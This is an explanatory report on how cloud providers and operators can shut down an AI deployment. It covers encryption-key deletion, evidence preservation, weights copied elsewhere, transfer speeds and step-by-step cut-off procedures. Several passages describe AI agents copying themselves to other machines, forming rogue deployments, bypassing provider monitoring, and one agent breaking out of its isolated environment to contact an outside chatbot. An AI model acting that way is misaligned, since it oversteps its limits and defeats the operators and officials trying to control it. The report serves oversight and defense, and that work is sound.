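According to the AWS security blog, a disk in continuous use for months or years shows no KMS activity in that period, although it would still need the key for a restart. A key with no recent activity may therefore protect data that is still in use.

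| Where the weights are | Effect of disabling the KMS key |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | None while the machine stays on |
| Disk attached to a running machine | None until someone detaches it |
| Detached disk | No machine can attach it |
| Encrypted snapshot | Nobody can build a usable disk from it |
| Storage bucket | Reading fails once AWS needs the key to decrypt the file |
| Unencrypted copy, or one under another key | None |

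The first row is an inference, because AWS describes only the disk. A model that has finished loading doesn't need to read its weights from the disk again, so if someone disabled the example deployment's keys, all eight copies would keep answering users. The machines could also still read the weights file through the attached disks, and a program on any machine could copy it to an unencrypted disk.

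The machines should therefore stop before anyone disables the keys. AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* recommends that customers who no longer want access to a disk's data detach the disk before making its key unusable. If the keys are disabled first, the operator's stored copies look locked, but the model is still running and can still be copied until the machines stop.

### The waiting period for deleting an AWS key

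Deleting an AWS KMS key is permanent, unlike disabling one, so AWS makes customers wait between 7 and 30 days before it deletes a key. The default is 30 days, and the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer than the scheduled one.

The key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, so the stored weights can't be read during the waiting period, except on a disk still attached to a running machine. Until that period ends, anyone with the right permissions can cancel the deletion, possibly including an agent that has the operator's credentials. Suspending the account should prevent this, but whoever orders the suspension should ask AWS to confirm that the waiting period continues.

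The example deployment has disks in two regions. If each region has its own key, both deletions can run at the same time and finish in about a week. AWS also offers multi-Region keys, which consist of a primary key in one region and replicas in others. The waiting period for the primary begins only after AWS has deleted the last replica:

7 days + 7 days = 14 days at the shortest setting

30 days + 30 days = 60 days at the default setting

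Deleting only the replica would achieve little, because the operator can recreate it from the primary.

Several other steps may look like cryptographic erasure but leave the data recoverable:

- **Rotating a key.** AWS keeps all earlier versions of the key material until the customer deletes the key itself, so old data stays readable.
- **Deleting imported key material.** Some customers supply their own material for a KMS key. They can delete it, which makes the key unusable, and import it again later. If they delete the KMS key itself, the same material won't recover data encrypted under a symmetric key, the type used for disks.
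- **Deleting a key kept in CloudHSM**, a service that gives the customer dedicated security hardware. Backups of that hardware may still contain the key material, and the customer has to delete them separately.
- **Closing the account.** The keys become inaccessible, but AWS says that KMS never deletes a key unless the customer has scheduled it. This is hard to reconcile with the closure guide, according to which AWS deletes an account's resources after 90 days. An official who needs proof of erasure should ask about the keys specifically.

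An operator can also hold its key outside AWS in an external key store. If the operator disconnects the store, AWS can't decrypt the data, and an investigator who obtains the disks from AWS could find the files unreadable. The operator can reconnect the store later, and deleting the KMS key doesn't affect the external key. An investigator may therefore need separate orders for AWS and whoever holds the external key.

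An operator that has agreed to destroy its weights should schedule deletion of the encryption keys before AWS suspends the account, since it can't delete anything afterwards. It can only do this for keys it manages itself, because AWS doesn't let customers delete keys that AWS manages or owns.

### Whether to delete or preserve

Keeping the data after a suspension lets a provider correct a mistake. Railway could recover from its suspension in May 2026 because its disks at Google still existed. If Google had deleted them as soon as it suspended the account, Railway would have had to rebuild from whatever backups it could reach. In the same situation, the operator of an AI model could lose the result of a long and expensive training run.

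Investigators need the stored data too. An agent's notes may show what it was trying to do and which outside accounts it used. Researchers can run the model from its saved weights in isolation to test whether it behaves the same way again. If the provider deletes all of this data, investigators will have to rely on logs and what the operator tells them.

The argument for deletion is that someone can use the stored files to restart the same system. A restored disk would contain the weights, the agent's notes and any access keys the agent had stored, so the agent could resume the task that caused the cut-off. The operator might avoid this by restoring a snapshot from before the trouble began. That helps if an intruder gave the agent bad instructions, but not if the fault is in the weights, which are the same in every snapshot.

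The effect of deletion depends largely on whether other copies exist. The example operator has two outside the first provider. Deleting the first provider's copies would slow a restart there, but the operator could start the model elsewhere the same day, and investigators would lose the evidence. Deletion improves safety most when the provider has the only copy, but that is also when a mistaken deletion does the most damage, because nobody can undo it.

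Providers can often preserve the data but prevent its use by stopping the machines, detaching the disks and blocking access to the keys while someone decides what to do. The operator can't restart the model from those files, but a successful appeal would restore everything. A provider's employee or an intruder might unlock the files, but locking first and deleting later is usually better because the provider can reverse a mistaken lock.

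AWS also has a narrower power to remove or disable access to specific content, such as a single file. Under its service terms, it may do this if it notifies a customer that content breaks the law, infringes someone's rights or violates a material term of the agreement, and the customer does not remove or disable access to it within two business days. AWS can act without notice if the content is illegal or threatens its services, or in response to a government request. An official could ask AWS to use this clause to disable access to the weights file without deleting it, so that it remains as evidence. As with a disabled key, a machine that had already loaded the model would keep running it.

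On Azure, the operator may be able to delete the evidence before anyone makes this decision. The option to delete a whole canceled subscription normally appears after seven days, but Microsoft lets the customer delete individual resources in a disabled subscription immediately. The one obstacle Microsoft mentions is immutable blobs, which are stored files that the customer has set so that nobody can change or remove them. They can also prevent the customer from deleting the subscription. The operator would need to make the files immutable before the cut-off, because it can't change its resources in a disabled subscription.

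### Legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction to preserve data for a lawsuit or an investigation. Google's data processing addendum and Microsoft's privacy documentation exempt data from deletion where the law requires storing it. AWS's closure guide doesn't mention this exception, but AWS would still have to obey a binding order.

Where European data protection law applies, Google's addendum makes an exception to deletion only when European law requires the data to be kept. Under a literal reading, a US court order might not qualify. Google would probably not ignore such an order, but lawyers might have to settle the conflict while the deletion period runs.

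A hold has to reach the provider before it deletes the data. Investigators have at least nine months after a policy suspension on Google Cloud, but they may have no time after a termination for cause on AWS, so in that case they should send the hold before the termination notice goes out.

A hold that binds only the operator may not prevent deletion. In Microsoft's faster deletion process, a customer's administrator enters a lockout code and Microsoft deletes all user data three days later, including data "under hold" in SharePoint Online and Exchange Online. Both are office services, so it is unclear how far the process applies to Azure disks. Investigators should still send the hold to Microsoft as well as to the operator.

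The hold should also cover the encryption keys. If it covers only the disks and snapshots, the provider could preserve all 62 but still delete the keys on schedule, after which nobody could read them.

### Logs that outlive an AWS account

A "trail" is the setting that makes CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, send copies of its records to a storage bucket. AWS keeps trails after it permanently closes an account, but this doesn't mean that it keeps the records. What survives depends on where the bucket is, as AWS explains:

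| Item | After the account closes |
|---|---|
| The trail itself | Remains, even after 90 days |
| Records in a bucket in the closed account | AWS deletes them with the bucket |
| Records in a bucket in another account | Remain, and new events can keep arriving |
| Event data stores in CloudTrail Lake, a service for searching records | AWS deletes them, typically after 90 days |
| CloudWatch log groups in the closed account | AWS deletes them, typically after 90 days |

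If the example operator had sent its trail to a bucket in the same account, investigators could find after 90 days that the trail still existed but the records were gone. They should ask for a copy of the bucket as soon as the cut-off takes effect, or have the trail delivered to a separate account beforehand.

Companies with several AWS accounts often have a better record. An organization trail collects events from all member accounts, and it keeps delivering them after a member account closes as long as the management account stays open. The events can include AWS's deletion of the remaining resources, which would help show when the disks and snapshots were deleted. If the customer has turned on log file validation, CloudTrail also continues to deliver an hourly file that indicates whether it created any logs, which can help investigators distinguish an hour without activity from an hour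 with missing records.

The operator can delete its CloudTrail trails before closing the account or ask AWS Support to delete them afterwards. This stops new records, but AWS leaves existing log files in the bucket, so an operator that wanted to hide its earlier actions would have to delete those files too.

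## Weights already copied outside the provider

Account termination affects the provider's machines, storage and encryption keys. A weights file that someone has already copied to another company's storage or their own computer is unchanged and can still run on other suitable hardware. When the first provider closes the example operator's account, the operator's office copy and the standby copy at the second provider remain intact.

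The operator can still read an encrypted outside copy if it holds the key itself, but if the key exists only in the closed account, the operator can't read the copy until it gets the account back.

Many operators run open-weight models, which the developer allows anyone to download, so some outside copies belong to people with no connection to the operator. Terminating the operator's account doesn't affect those copies. An official who wants to stop a model everywhere should first find out whether its weights are public.

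### How fast the weights can leave

Dividing the example model's 1,600 gigabits of weights by the speed of the connection gives the transfer time.

| Connection | Time to copy 200 GB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 160 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours |

Real transfers usually take somewhat longer, because other traffic shares the connection and the disk may not keep up.

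The same sum can show how fast a connection the operator needs to get the weights out before the machines stop:

| Time available | Slowest connection that is fast enough |
|---|---|
| 19 minutes, the most that Google's shutdown of Railway seems to have taken | 1.4 gigabits per second |
| 4 hours, as in the slow region of the earlier example | 111 megabits per second |
| 24 hours, Google's usual period for correcting a violation | 19 megabits per second |
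| 30 days, AWS's notice for termination without cause | 0.6 megabits per second |

An operator with a day's notice could send the file over many home internet connections. With 30 days, almost any connection would do.

A closure that takes several hours is a closer contest. At 100 megabits per second, the operator could copy 180 GB in the four hours before the slow region stops:

4 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.1 gigabits = 1,440 gigabits, or 180 GB

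The model would probably not work with a tenth of the weights missing. But data center connections are often much faster than this, and at 1 gigabit per second the operator would finish with more than three and a half hours to spare.

A sudden suspension can therefore leave an operator without its weights if it has no other copy. The example operator made its outside copies long before any dispute, so it doesn't need to transfer them.

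### What a copy needs before it works again

A working copy needs the weights, enough GPU memory, and serving software (the program that receives requests and returns answers). The example operator kept only the weights outside the first provider, so it has to find or rebuild the rest.

| Requirement | Office server | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Already there | Already there |
| GPU memory | Depends on the server | None until the operator rents machines |
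| Serving software | The operator has to install it | The operator has to install it |
| Money and access | Electricity and staff | Rent, and the provider's agreement to supply GPUs |
| Agent's notes and users' data | Missing | Missing |

Suppose that the office server has four GPUs with 80 GB each. It can hold one copy of the model:

4 GPUs × 80 GB = 320 GB

320 GB − 200 GB of weights = 120 GB left over

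Each of the eight rented machines had 440 GB left over for conversations and the serving software. If memory limits how many requests the server can handle, the office copy can do about 27% of the work of one rented copy:

120 GB ÷ 440 GB = 27%

27% of 50 requests = about 14 requests at a time

The full service handled 400 requests at a time, so the office server would replace about 3% of it. If processing speed is the limit instead, the better comparison is the number of GPUs:

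4 GPUs ÷ 64 GPUs = 6%

The operator could raise the lower figure by compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, though this usually reduces quality somewhat. The file would shrink to 100 GB and leave 220 GB free, enough for 25 requests at a time, or 6% of the original service. If the office server only stores backups and has no GPUs, it can replace almost none of the service until the operator buys GPUs.

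The second provider could replace the whole service only if it has 64 GPUs available and is willing to rent them to this customer. At the earlier price of $2 per GPU per hour, one machine with eight GPUs would cost $384 a day and restore an eighth of the capacity. An operator that has used the second provider only for storage may have to request GPU access and wait. Parler, which was not an AI company, took five weeks to return with another host.

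General-purpose serving software is free to download, but many AI products also depend on a large amount of their own code. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published some of the code for Claude Code, its programming agent. Fortune (2026) reported that the leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files and no model weights. An operator that saved only its weights lacks this kind of code and may need weeks to rewrite it.

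The example operator's agent would also restart without its notes, which were on the first provider's disks. It would not know which tasks it had begun or which customers it was working for, and it would lack any access keys it had stored on those disks. If the office copy was made before the latest round of training, the model will also be out of date.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

In 2025, Microsoft cut off some of a customer's services after the customer had apparently moved its data elsewhere. The data was an archive of phone calls, but a customer could move model weights the same way.

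On August 6, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence for parts of the report. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message from Microsoft's president to its staff, announced that the company had disabled specified subscriptions belonging to Israel's defense ministry, including some storage and AI services.

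| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 6 | The Guardian publishes its report |
| August 7 | The transfer begins, according to a later complaint |
| August 15 | Microsoft announces a review |
| September 25 | Microsoft announces that it has disabled the services |
| December 4 | The Irish Times reports the complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator |

The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a republished Guardian article, put Unit 8200's archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. Its sources said the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August. The Decoder cites leaked documents listing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Azure, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

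The evidence for a transfer in August is strong. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, gave the regulator screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the group alleged that Microsoft had helped with the transfer by raising the customer's storage quotas, which limit how much data it can move at one time. Microsoft denied that the transfer had impeded its investigation, but told the newspaper that the customer had chosen to move the data in August. This statement confirms a transfer, but not that every recording was moved or that the unit deleted the originals.

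The data's destination is less clear. The complaint describes a transfer to Israel, while The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to use AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian. Microsoft told The Irish Times that its investigation had ultimately led the customer to store the data with another provider, but a decision in September can't have caused a transfer in August. The data may have gone to Israel first and to a second provider later. Microsoft's final report on the matter, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, only refers to press reports of a planned move to a competitor.

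An archive of this size takes much longer to move than a model. If the unit moved all 8,000 terabytes between August 7 and August 15, it needed an average speed of about 93 gigabits per second:

8,000 terabytes × 8 = 64 million gigabits

64 million gigabits ÷ 691,200 seconds = about 93 gigabits per second

At that speed, copying out the example model's weights would take about 17 seconds. A provider can delay the transfer of a huge archive by refusing to raise a quota, but a 200 GB file may well fit within a large customer's existing limits.

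The unit did lose services it had been using to process the recordings. Israel Hayom (2025) reported on the day of the announcement that moving to another cloud would take time and technical effort. Analysts expected intelligence analysis to become less efficient in the short term but did not expect the change to paralyze the unit. The unit has not published anything that would show whether this forecast was right.

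Microsoft's announcement could hardly have surprised the customer, since it came seven weeks after the newspaper report. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the services complied with the terms. This is fairer to a customer that may have complied, but it also gives one that broke the terms time to copy whatever it wants to keep.

### Whether a cut-off still matters once the weights are out

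Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) wrote in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very challenging once malicious actors or the public have them. They considered it fairly simple, technically, to shut down a system that runs only in data centers, but were unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. They suggested further research into last resorts such as switching off parts of the electrical grid, which would harm a great many people who had nothing to do with the model.

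Officials would have to find every copy, and they can't know how many exist. Anyone with one remaining copy can make more. Terminating an account at one provider removes some copies and may warn the holders of the others.

Some kinds of harm also need very little hardware. If a model can explain how to make a dangerous weapon, one malicious user with a private copy might be enough to cause harm.

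An AI agent might also hold an outside copy. Researchers have shown in tests that some models can copy themselves to other computers without human help. Min's *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* describes a May 2026 experiment in which a model from the Chinese company Alibaba spread across computers in four countries. The experiment took place in a controlled setting, and the researchers at Palisade Research had deliberately made the machines vulnerable. Real networks often have better defenses. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the experiment installed copies of Alibaba's model because they did not have access to their own weights.

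Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warns on the basis of this work that people are quickly nearing the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world (quoted in Landymore, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). If he is right, a provider has to act before the first copy leaves, and cutting off the account later mostly limits the damage at that provider.

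The opposing view is that a model owes most of its influence to the hardware, users and income around it. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how AI companies should respond to incidents, notes that most AI deployments, especially those at scale, run on large clusters owned by cloud providers. Few people own 64 suitable GPUs. After the cut-off, the example operator's office server can do 3% to 6% of the earlier work. If the full service brought in $6,000 a day, that share would bring in roughly $200 to $375 a day, which might not pay for one engineer.

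An operator rebuilding at scale also becomes easier to find. It has to rent or buy GPUs, pay for them and attract users, and each step leaves records with another company. The same applies to a rogue agent. A few copies on scattered computers may go unnoticed for a long time, but thousands of copies doing useful work need a lot of hardware and electricity, which someone has to pay for.

Researchers cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argue that an agent's ability to copy itself does not automatically make it dangerous, and that its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more. A copy on an office server with no internet connection can do much less than the same model with thousands of users and access to their email.

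Reasonable evidence supported this second view in early 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed whether agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security measures.

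That assessment is now nine months old, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It also covered agents inside AI companies, whose security staff can investigate and shut down machines they control, so it is weaker evidence about copies on strangers' computers.

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tested five models, of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best. The models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up deployments that lasted. These obstacles could make a cut-off more effective. Current models are far more capable, so these results are a poor guide to what an agent can do today. They do suggest that a provider should check who its customers are, and Barnett and colleagues recommend strict identity checks at cloud providers and online financial services to slow the spread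 of rogue AI.

The second view depends on other providers refusing to serve the operator. If the second provider rents the example operator 64 GPUs on the day of the cut-off, the operator recovers most of its lost capacity once it has rebuilt its software. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, proposes making cloud providers legally liable so that they have a reason to check that agents on their hardware are safe. A provider that found an unsafe agent could then switch off the part of its system that the agent was using.

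Liability would give the second provider a reason to be careful even if no official had contacted it. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest strengthening the arrangement with international agreements modeled on those for cyberattacks, so that providers in many countries together form a decentralized off-switch. They acknowledge that it would be less effective against an AI that can manipulate or bypass the provider's monitoring. It also wouldn't reach the office server, which no provider owns. A provider that fears being sued may cut off harmless customers, since that mistake would usually cost it less than hosting a dangerous agent.

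Both views are partly right, because some uses of a model need more hardware than others. The table applies this to the example operator, assuming it keeps the office server but can't rent GPUs elsewhere.

| Use of the outside copy | Effect of losing the first provider |
|---|---|
| Serving the public | At least 94% of capacity gone |
| Running hundreds of agents at once | Mostly stopped |
| Further large-scale training | Stopped or greatly delayed |
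| Answering a few private users | Little or none |
| Giving the file to someone else | None |

For a model that is dangerous only at scale, such as one running a very large fraud, a cut-off is worth ordering even when outside copies exist. If a single answer could cause a disaster, a cut-off offers much less protection, and officials should put more effort into finding the copies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, lists as an open question how much proliferation would make an off-switch infeasible. It doesn't offer a number, and one number probably couldn't cover both dangers.

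Even a temporary loss of capacity can be useful. If the operator needs two weeks to rebuild its service, possible victims of an attack can use that time to repair their systems. The benefit shrinks if the operator has already prepared a replacement, so an official should ask about standby machines as well as standby files.

### Getting copies back by law

A court can order an operator to delete its outside copies, hand them over or stop using them. This works best when the operator cooperates or has a business in the same country that it doesn't want to lose. The court can also order the second provider to block the standby copy, and the police may be able to seize the office server.

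None of these steps proves that no other copy exists. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the operator could have put another copy on a drive that nobody has mentioned. Investigators can look for records of large transfers and question staff, but finding nothing doesn't rule out another copy. A foreign court may also refuse to enforce the order, or take months to decide.

The complaint about Microsoft illustrates the problem of timing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that the transfer had put the recordings beyond the reach of European governments, which could no longer seize or audit them. The Irish Times reported the complaint almost four months after the alleged start of the transfer, and the regulator was still assessing it. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. For Microsoft, whose revenue was $281.7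 billion, the maximum would be:

$281.7 billion × 4% = about $11.3 billion

A fine that large could make providers more careful about future transfers, but it would not bring the recordings back. The law also protects only personal data, so it may not apply to a weights file.

### Takedown requests

A takedown request asks a website to remove material, usually because it infringes copyright. The request can quickly make a public copy harder to find. The Claude Code leak is a useful comparison, although it involved source code, not weights.

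Anthropic sent takedown requests to GitHub, where many people had posted the leaked code. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* says that GitHub first reported acting against a network of about 8,100 repositories, which hold projects' files. Anthropic then withdrew most of the request and limited it to one repository and 96 copies of it. A broad request can remove a lot of material quickly, but it may also affect people who have done nothing wrong.

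According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, a programmer used AI tools to rewrite the leaked code in different programming languages, and that version stayed online despite the takedowns. Someone with a copy of a model's weights could similarly alter them by compressing them or training them a little further. The altered file would no longer match the original, so a website that searched only for identical files would miss it.

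Weights spread more slowly than code because the files are larger. At 100 megabits per second, the leaked Claude Code file (59.8 MB) takes about five seconds to download, while the example model takes 4.4 hours. A website might therefore remove the weights before many people have finished downloading them. But a takedown can't delete copies people have already downloaded, and a website in another country may ignore a takedown request. It may also be harder to claim copyright over weights, which a training process generates, than over code that programmers wrote.

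### Tying the weights to particular hardware

A technical lock could make an outside copy useless even if no one finds it. The developer would encrypt the weights and keep the key inside approved chips, which would decrypt the weights only for use on the chip. Someone who copied the file to an ordinary GPU would be unable to read it. Alternatively, the developer could design the model to work properly only on a certain kind of hardware.

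If the first provider owned the only approved chips, a cut-off would also disable the copies in the operator's office and at the second provider. The operator would have good reasons to refuse such an arrangement, because a mistaken suspension like Railway's would lock it out of every copy, and it would need permission to move to a cheaper provider.

Hardware-specific models are not ready for use. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave them their lowest readiness rating, which they used for measures that lack working prototypes or have important details still undefined. They claimed only that such a model could not easily run on other hardware after a leak, so a determined attacker might still get it running.

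A lock can also fail if someone obtains approved chips or extracts the decrypted weights from a chip's memory. It protects only files that were encrypted before they were copied out. If the example operator had introduced such a lock the day before the cut-off, the older, unencrypted copy on its office server would still have worked.

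## Carrying out a cut-off and checking that it worked

Closing an account is easy to order, but it can take hours to take effect, and it removes the tools that would show whether it worked. It is safer to stop the machines first, while someone can still see and control them, and to close the account near the end.

### The order of the steps

This order suits an operator that is cooperating:

1. List every account, region and stored copy, and any customers whose safety depends on the service. Nobody can stop a machine in an account they don't know about.
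2. Block network traffic to and from the machines, so that an agent can't send out its weights or notes.
3. Revoke access keys and end active sessions. Otherwise anyone who holds the keys, including an agent, could lift the block or start new machines.
4. Copy the machines' memory if investigators need it, then stop the machines.
5. Preserve the disks, snapshots and logs, preferably in a separate account.
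6. Suspend or close the account. This may catch machines and keys that were missing from the list.
7. Decide whether to delete the stored data. This comes last because nobody can reverse it.

Compiling a full list takes time, and there may not be much if an agent is attacking other systems. The operator can immediately block and stop the machines it knows about, then finish the list while they are off.

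Providers' own guidance is to collect evidence before fully isolating a machine. AWS has published an automated procedure for a machine that a customer suspects an intruder has taken over. Before changing anything, it saves the machine's details and a screenshot of its console, and starts snapshots of all its disks. It then guards the machine against accidental deletion, removes the permissions that let programs on it act in the account, and collects information from its memory. After that, it places the machine behind a firewall with no rules that allow traffic in or out. AWS's *Automate incident response and forensics* also puts full isolation after the customer has copied the memory and disks.

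That order works well for a web server with ordinary malware. Isolating the machine too early could cut off the tool that collects the memory and alert the intruder. *Deployment Corrections* notes that security staff sometimes avoid alerting an attacker they want to study. Delaying isolation is riskier with an AI system, because its weights could be sent out over a fast connection within minutes. A reasonable compromise is to block all traffic except the collection tool's connection and start the disk snapshots at the same time. The memory copy will probably cover only the host's ordinary memory, in which case the conversations held on the GPUs are lost when the machine stops.

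An operator who blocks traffic should block it in both directions, so that an agent can't keep sending commands to other systems. AWS's *Containment* distinguishes between blocking traffic from a particular source, removing access permissions, and blocking traffic to a particular target. The operator should also check that existing connections have closed, since a new firewall rule may apply only to new connections.

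Deleting a key may not be enough, because a program that has already signed in can hold a temporary credential that works until it expires. The operator also has to revoke active sessions. Keys to other companies' services have to be handled separately, because only those companies can cancel them.

Before stopping the machines, the operator has to prevent them from being replaced. Packt's *A common approach to an infrastructure security incident*, part of a textbook on AWS security, tells readers to detach an affected machine from its Auto Scaling group and remove it from any load balancer, which distributes requests among machines. But AWS may start a replacement if the group's chosen size stays the same. To shut down the whole service, the operator should first set that size to zero.

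A single command starts AWS's automated procedure, but only if the customer has already installed the tools it depends on. AWS says the procedure can cut the time needed to gather data from hours or days to minutes. An operator that hasn't set it up would have to do the same work by hand during the emergency, on eight machines in the example deployment.

If the operator refuses to cooperate or has lost control of its keys, the provider should suspend the account at the start. This replaces revoking the keys one by one. Whoever requests the suspension should also ask the provider to stop the machines and block their traffic, since AWS doesn't promise that suspension does either.

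### What goes wrong when closure comes first

After an AWS account closes, the operator can sign in only to see past bills, change account settings or contact support. The operator can no longer read its logs, list its machines or change a firewall rule. In the earlier example, where the second region ran for four hours after the closure, the operator would know that half its service might still be running but could only contact AWS about it.

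AWS emails a confirmation of the closure within a few minutes. An official who accepts this email as proof could declare success while 32 GPUs are still running.

Reopening the account to recover the logs might also restart the model if nobody stopped the machines or reduced the Auto Scaling groups before the closure. AWS restarts charges for the services that remained in the account, which suggests that some of them become active again.

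Several smaller problems are easier to solve beforehand:

- Only the root user can close a standalone account, and only through AWS's website. An engineer with ordinary administrator access can't do it, and neither can a script.
- AWS doesn't remove the root user's second sign-in device when the account closes. The operator should keep the device for the full 90 days, or it may be unable to sign in and ask for the account back.
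- Subscriptions to software from AWS Marketplace, the company's software store, don't end automatically. AWS tells customers to terminate the machines running that software and then cancel the subscription. The operator should copy the disks first, because termination may delete them.

### Who can do each step

The operator can carry out most of the steps itself, and it is the only party likely to know about every copy of the weights. A government usually doesn't control any of the machines, so it has to act through someone who does.

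| Step | Operator | Provider | Reseller | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List accounts and copies | Yes, including outside copies | Only accounts in its own cloud | Only accounts it bills | Can demand records |
| Block traffic | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Can request or order it |
| Revoke keys and sessions | Yes | Yes, for its own cloud | Usually not | Can request or order it |
| Stop machines | Yes | Yes | On Azure, by cancelling the subscription | Can request or order it |
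| Preserve evidence | Yes, until it loses access | Yes, with limits on reading it | No | Can impose a legal hold |
| Suspend the account | No | Yes | Yes, but on Google Cloud the machines keep running | Can request or order it |
| Close the account or subscription | Yes | Yes | On Azure | Can request or order it |
| Delete stored data | Yes, but on AWS only before suspension | Yes | Usually not | May need a court order |

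Some entries depend on the contract, particularly for resellers, which may also manage a customer's machines. Whoever plans the cut-off should write a name and an out-of-hours telephone number next to each step.

A company should also decide in advance who may order a cut-off. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The company's security team identifies the problem by 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep. The team leader checks the response plan, orders an emergency shutdown without further approval, and alerts government contacts and the companies that supply the computers. Without such a plan, the model might have kept running until someone senior woke up and approved the shutdown.

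Giving many people this power makes a mistaken shutdown more likely. *Deployment Corrections* cites Toyota's production line as an example of sharing such power widely, because any worker there can pull a cord to stop work. A pause on a production line is usually short, but Railway was down for almost eight hours after a nine-minute suspension. It would therefore be sensible to let junior staff block traffic or stop machines, and to leave closure and deletion to someone more senior.

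### Proposals for providers since 2023

*Deployment Corrections* is mainly about what AI developers should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, but an appendix proposes a role for cloud providers. Developers, regulators and providers would agree on a plan. For each kind of incident, the plan would set out where each party gets its information, what it can do, what it is responsible for, when it has to tell the others, and how it makes decisions.

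The appendix also lists tools that providers could use:

- reports on how much AI computing power each customer uses
- identity checks on customers who rent a large amount, for example new customers with more than 1,000 chips for three months
- a telephone line between providers and law enforcement, along with a government power to shut off models that someone is misusing
- registration or licensing of models that run at a large scale
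- ways to trace an incident back to the customer who rented the machines and the developer of the model
- shutdown of the model itself

Measuring each customer's usage takes little extra work, because providers already bill by usage. Tracing an attack to an AI deployment is harder, because the victim may not know that an AI system was responsible, let alone whose machines it ran on. *Deployment Corrections* suggests marking models' output so that investigators can identify the source, and acknowledges that tracing needs further development.

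Under the illustrative 1,000-chip threshold, the example operator would face no check because it rents only 64 GPUs, about 6% of that number. A larger customer could also avoid a check by splitting its machines among several accounts, so a provider would have to add up everything each customer rents.

*Deployment Corrections* gives providers a more central role when a model's weights are public. The developer can't withdraw such a model, so the company that owns the machines it runs on may be the only one able to identify who is running it and turn it off.

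Governments have since focused mainly on developers. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the EU AI Act requires the most advanced AI companies to adopt a policy for managing severe risks. According to CPO Magazine, California, New York and Illinois have passed bills that require developers to implement similar policies, and the Illinois bill also requires them to report critical safety failures within 72 hours.

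The AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that the act was introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 and was still a bill on August 10. It also reports that the European Union had just gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine the companies behind them.

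These measures could make a developer more prepared to stop its own model, but they don't set up the shared plan or the telephone line for cloud providers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* comes closer. It proposes that governments require companies that host and run AI models, among others, to secure the systems they control. The proposal has no legal force. For now, an official who needs a provider to act quickly probably has to rely on the provider's standard contract and any existing contacts.

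### A developer's own stop

A developer can often stop its model much faster than a provider can close an account. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job using one of the company's models. It stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the process:

1. Another model monitors the job and flags a possible problem.
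2. The monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the serving software checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores the results of recent permission checks. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

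If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. AWS's machines, by contrast, keep running when the control plane is unavailable. OpenAI's design allows more outages so that a broken control system can't leave a model running unchecked.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, includes this stop among several layers of protection, such as isolated environments and monitoring. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) summarizes an incident from that document in which most of the delay came after detection. On September 20, an agent in training found a flaw in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The job stopped after two and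 a half hours.

2.5 hours = 9,000 seconds

35 ÷ 9,000 = about 0.4%

If that review had ended with an order to Control Room, the 35 seconds would have been a tiny part of the total delay. Most of the delay came between the start of the review and the stop. A faster switch, including a provider's cut-off, helps only if someone is ready to use it.

| | OpenAI's stop for research jobs | Cut-off by a cloud provider |
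|---|---|---|
| Time after the order | Up to 35 seconds | No published limit; possibly hours for an AWS closure |
| Works without the developer's help | No | Yes |
| Can stop one job alone | Yes | Only if the provider knows which machines it uses |
| Stored weights | Remain | Remain until deletion |
| Access keys | Still work | No longer work on the account |

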